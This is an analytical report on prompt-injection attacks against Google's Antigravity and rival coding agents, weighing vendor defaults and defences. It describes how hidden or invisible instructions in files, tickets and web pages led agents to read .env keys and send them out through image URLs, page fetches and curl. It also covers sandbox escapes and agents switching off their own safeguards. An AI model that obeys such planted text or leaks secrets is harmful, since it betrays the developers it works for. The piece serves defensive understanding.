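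There is a good case for much of what Google did. It released Antigravity as a free public preview, warned users about data theft at the start, published a description of the problem within days and added Secure Mode within three weeks. It could not promise a complete fix, because nobody has one for prompt injection. In June 2026, Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, could still leak a key through a displayed image, a route on Google's own list, and they found no single line of code to patch. A company that waited for a complete fix could not release a coding agent, and many developers plainly want one.

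Even without a complete repair, Google could have changed Antigravity's defaults, because doing so did not require making the model harder to fool. Google chose the sites on the allowlist, recommended a mode in which the agent decides when to ask for approval, and restricted the agent's file-reading tools but not its terminal. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that "relatively simple bug fixes" would give users a secure product from the start. That may be optimistic, given the trouble the sandbox later caused, but deleting one entry from the allowlist would be a simple fix.

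TechTalks objected that disclaimers and user vigilance are no substitute for secure defaults. The objection is especially strong here because Google told security researchers and new users different things. On the Bug Hunters page, which security researchers read, Google admitted that nothing enforced the agent's caution with sensitive files. New users saw a general warning, then a setup screen where Google recommended letting the agent judge for itself. Google could have kept the warning and required approval of terminal commands by default, though users would have faced many more prompts.

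## What other researchers said and found

On 25 November 2025, the day Willison wrote about PromptArmor's demonstration, Johann Rehberger published five findings of his own on Embrace The Red. None of them depended on the browser subagent or on a web page supplied by the user. Rehberger planted his instructions in source files and in a work ticket:

1. Instructions in a source file made the agent download a script from the internet and run it, under the default setting that let the agent judge which commands were safe.
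2. The agent followed instructions written in special Unicode characters that do not show up on screen.
3. Antigravity had no means of asking for approval before the agent used tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services such as a company's task tracker.
4. The agent read a .env file and sent the contents to an attacker through its built-in tool for fetching web pages, also without asking.
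5. The agent leaked a .env file by displaying an image whose web address contained the secrets.

The leak through the page-fetching tool is the closest to PromptArmor's attack, but it is simpler because the main agent sends the data itself, without starting a second agent. A developer who had never switched on the browser tools could still have had keys stolen this way. PromptArmor had mentioned three such leaks without describing them, and Rehberger's two may be among them.

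Invisible characters are harder to guard against than one-point type, which a suspicious developer can find by pasting the page into an editor. Even a careful code review will miss characters that the editor does not display. Rehberger recommended scanning for them automatically. He had first reported the problem to Google when its chatbot was still called Bard. According to Embrace The Red, Google had not fixed it in the Gemini models or their API, so products built on Gemini inherited it.

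Rehberger traced the two data leaks to Windsurf, which had received his reports in May 2025, about two months before Google licensed its technology. He quickly got an image attack he had written for Windsurf to work in Antigravity. This is good evidence that the flaw survived the move to Google, but it does not show that anyone at Google knew about it. Google has not said whether it ever saw the reports.

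### Whether the demonstration was realistic

Luca Beurer-Kellner, posting as lbeurerkellner, said on Hacker News that demonstrations like PromptArmor's "cheat a bit" by having the user send the agent to the attacker's page, though he called the work a good finding. Another commenter went further, comparing the attack to installing a malicious software package by name, where the developer is responsible for checking what they install. Someone replied that a package's dependencies are at least fixed, whereas a language model's response to a page is hard to predict or trace.

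Rehberger's work ticket is a better test of the objection. The ticket was in Linear, a project-tracking service, and contained invisible instructions. When the developer had the agent fetch it, the agent followed the instructions, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. Fetching a ticket is routine and doesn't mean the developer has decided to trust everyone who can write in the tracker. But the attacker still has to get text into a ticket, which is easy if a company turns customers' bug reports into tickets and harder if only employees can write them.

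Rehberger complained on Embrace The Red that people often misunderstand his demonstrations by focusing on where he put the instructions. He has a point, since the agent processes tickets, source files and web pages in much the same way. The location can still affect how often an attack succeeds, because a developer may be more careful with a stranger's guide than with a ticket from the company's own tracker.

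### Antigravity's defaults or a problem with every agent

Commenters on Hacker News also disagreed about how much Google was to blame for the attack. The user jsmith99 wrote that there was "nothing specific to Gemini and Antigravity here" and that every coding tool with terminal access had the problem. IshKebab thought Google deserved some blame for encouraging users to let commands run automatically. Another user, connor4312, considered the lack of a confirmation prompt central to the attack and said that Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, asks the user before opening an untrusted address.

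These opinions are about different steps of the attack. jsmith99 is right that the hidden text could have misled any agent built on a current language model. Antigravity's settings, which Google had chosen, then determined whether the keys left the computer without a prompt. Willison asked connor4312 whether Copilot would also detect a terminal command that contacted the same address. If it did not, a prompt in the browser would protect the user only from attacks through the browser.

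### Later tests of Antigravity

CovertSwarm's *When Your IDE Becomes An Insider* describes two tests made about two months after Antigravity's launch. In the first, the developer typed only "read main". The agent opened the project's main file and found a comment referring to a second file. It opened that file too and followed the instructions there to run a command that launched the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have launched something else. Beurer-Kellner's objection is weak here because the user had only asked the agent to read code, although an attacker would have to get both files into the project.

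In the second test, the developer asked for help with an unfamiliar software library and pointed Antigravity to its documentation on GitHub. Instructions planted in the documentation made the agent read the project's .env file and send the names and values of the keys to CovertSwarm's server. The agent used curl, the terminal program Willison had wondered about when he read PromptArmor's account, so the attack did not need the browser.

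This result also makes webhook.site look less important, because the attack would have worked even if Google had removed the site from the Browser URL Allowlist. The allowlist did not cover the terminal, and CovertSwarm's agent contacted the firm's own server. CovertSwarm did not report which model it used, how many attempts it made or whether the project's .gitignore listed the .env file.

Odson and Morris published their test on 17 June 2026 for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems. They planted a key in the computer's environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to running programs. The user gave Antigravity a link and asked it to do what the page said. The page looked empty in a browser, but the agent found instructions in the page's markup, retrieved the key through the terminal and put it in an image's address. When the chat window loaded the image,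 the key went to the attacker's server. The user had approved the operation, but the approval prompt described it in harmless terms and showed neither the command nor the destination.

Of these tests, this one is the most open to Beurer-Kellner's objection, because the user explicitly asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. It still adds to the earlier tests because the key was not in a file, so a restriction on reading .env files would not have protected it.

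CovertSwarm and 0DIN sell security services, as PromptArmor does, and neither gave a success rate. But the tests differed in where the instructions came from and how the data got out, so Google could not have stopped them all by blocking one route.

### Other coding agents

Before testing Antigravity, 0DIN had used a similar attack on Cursor. According to Odson and Morris, that attack placed its instructions in a poisoned code repository and sent the data out through the terminal, but the agent again collected and leaked the environment variables.

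In July 2026, Pillar Security reported seven flaws in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* explains that the agents followed their sandboxes' rules but could still affect trusted programs outside. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI shared one flaw. Pillar studied sandbox escapes rather than credential theft, but its attacks began like PromptArmor's, with an instruction hidden in material the agent reads.

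Cursor's developers patched a flaw that had let commands run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a bounty. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised one as "of exceptional quality", but it lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit, and it did not patch them. Google's reasoning has some merit, since the developer must first trust a malicious project. According to The Next Web, Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day.

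A year after PromptArmor's demonstration, several of Antigravity's competitors had similar problems with their built-in browsers. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers found a class of flaws in the browsers embedded in five tools, including Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could steal credentials, access local files and get agents to switch off their own safeguards.

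The tools do not seem equally vulnerable, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent check and 19.03% with full access.

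Anthropic paid for this comparison and came out ahead in it. The testers connected both products to a browser of their own, leaving out the protections in each company's browser extension, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products. The test did not include Antigravity, but the gap between the two Codex figures suggests that a product's settings can make a large difference even when the model is the same, which supports the commenters who blamed Google's defaults.

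### Limiting what a stolen key is worth

The spending-capped, non-production keys that Willison recommended would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, only limited the bill the attacker could run up. They place a modest burden on the developer, who has to maintain a second account and do without the agent's help when something breaks in the live system. Willison keeps a separate organisation on the hosting service Fly.io for this purpose, with its own spending limit and a key that cannot access his other projects.

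For many companies the code that PromptArmor's agent also leaked may be the greater loss, since they can cancel a stolen key.

On Hacker News, raw_anon_1111 argued that developers should never keep cloud keys in a project file. Developers could instead put the keys in their home folder, where Amazon's software can find them, or use a service that stores secrets. PromptArmor's hidden text targeted the keys in the .env file, so moving them would have defeated that version of the attack. But an attacker could write a version that targets the home folder, which an agent running commands under the developer's account can usually read too.

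### Giving the agent fewer tools

Switching off the browser tools would have broken PromptArmor's chain at the last step, but it would also have stopped the agent from testing web applications. CovertSwarm's result shows that the attacker could then have used the terminal instead. Without a terminal, the agent could not have used `cat` to get around the .gitignore restriction, so it probably would not have leaked the keys. But it could still have sent out the project's code through the page-fetching tool or an image. To block all these routes, a developer would have to remove or restrict each of them, and the agent could then neither run its code nor look anything up.

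As a compromise, Rehberger suggested letting MCP tools that only read information run freely and requiring approval for those that can change something or contact the outside world. He admitted on Embrace The Red that read-only tools can leak data too. He also liked a GitHub Copilot feature that shows the developer what an MCP tool has returned and lets them decide whether to pass it to the model. A similar feature for web pages might have exposed PromptArmor's one-point text if the developer had reread the whole guide as plain text, but it would not have exposed invisible characters.

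### Approving every action

CovertSwarm and Rehberger both advised developers to turn off automatic execution and approve terminal commands by hand. In PromptArmor's attack, this would have given the developer several chances to refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little about how carefully they review commands, because most commands are harmless, so the company also paid for an experiment.

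A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with auto mode. But a developer facing PromptArmor's attack would have had more trouble spotting the danger than the testers did, since printing a configuration file does not look clearly dangerous.

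People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of individual prompts. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure does not measure how well they spot attacks. Still, a single plan that named the data and the outside site might have alerted the developer better than a series of separate commands.

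Auto mode is meant to spare users the constant prompts of manual approval, and it blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. It uses a separate classifier to check each action, whereas Antigravity's Auto setting at launch left the judgement to the agent. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, a step that PromptArmor's attack required.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agreed that such a check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Within three weeks, Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of his attempts, although it was not a typical prompt injection.

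### Isolating the agent

Rehberger concluded from that work that developers should run unattended agents in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). They should also restrict and monitor the sandbox's network connections and keep home folders and cloud credentials out of its reach. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed that this is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

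A virtual machine would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack if it contained the whole project, including the .env file, and had an open internet connection. Leaving the keys out would have protected them but not the code. Blocking outside connections, from the browser as well as the terminal, would have protected both. A separate machine is also safer than a sandbox on the developer's own computer, where other programs may use files that the agent has written, as they did in Pillar's tests.

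One Hacker News commenter, nrhrjrjrjtntbt, argued that a firewall would not be useful because it would have to block every site where strangers can post, including GitHub and Wikipedia. This is a strong argument against relying on a firewall to keep out malicious instructions. Using one to stop stolen data from leaving is easier, since an attacker who can post on Wikipedia still cannot read its server logs. GitHub would remain a risk if the agent is allowed to publish there.

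The drawback is that the agent can no longer browse freely, so the developer has to save any documentation it needs into the project beforehand. Another commenter said their employer already uses coding tools that cannot reach the internet, and that colleagues find them very useful. This approach would suit PromptArmor's Oracle scenario less well, since the developer would need a live connection for testing.
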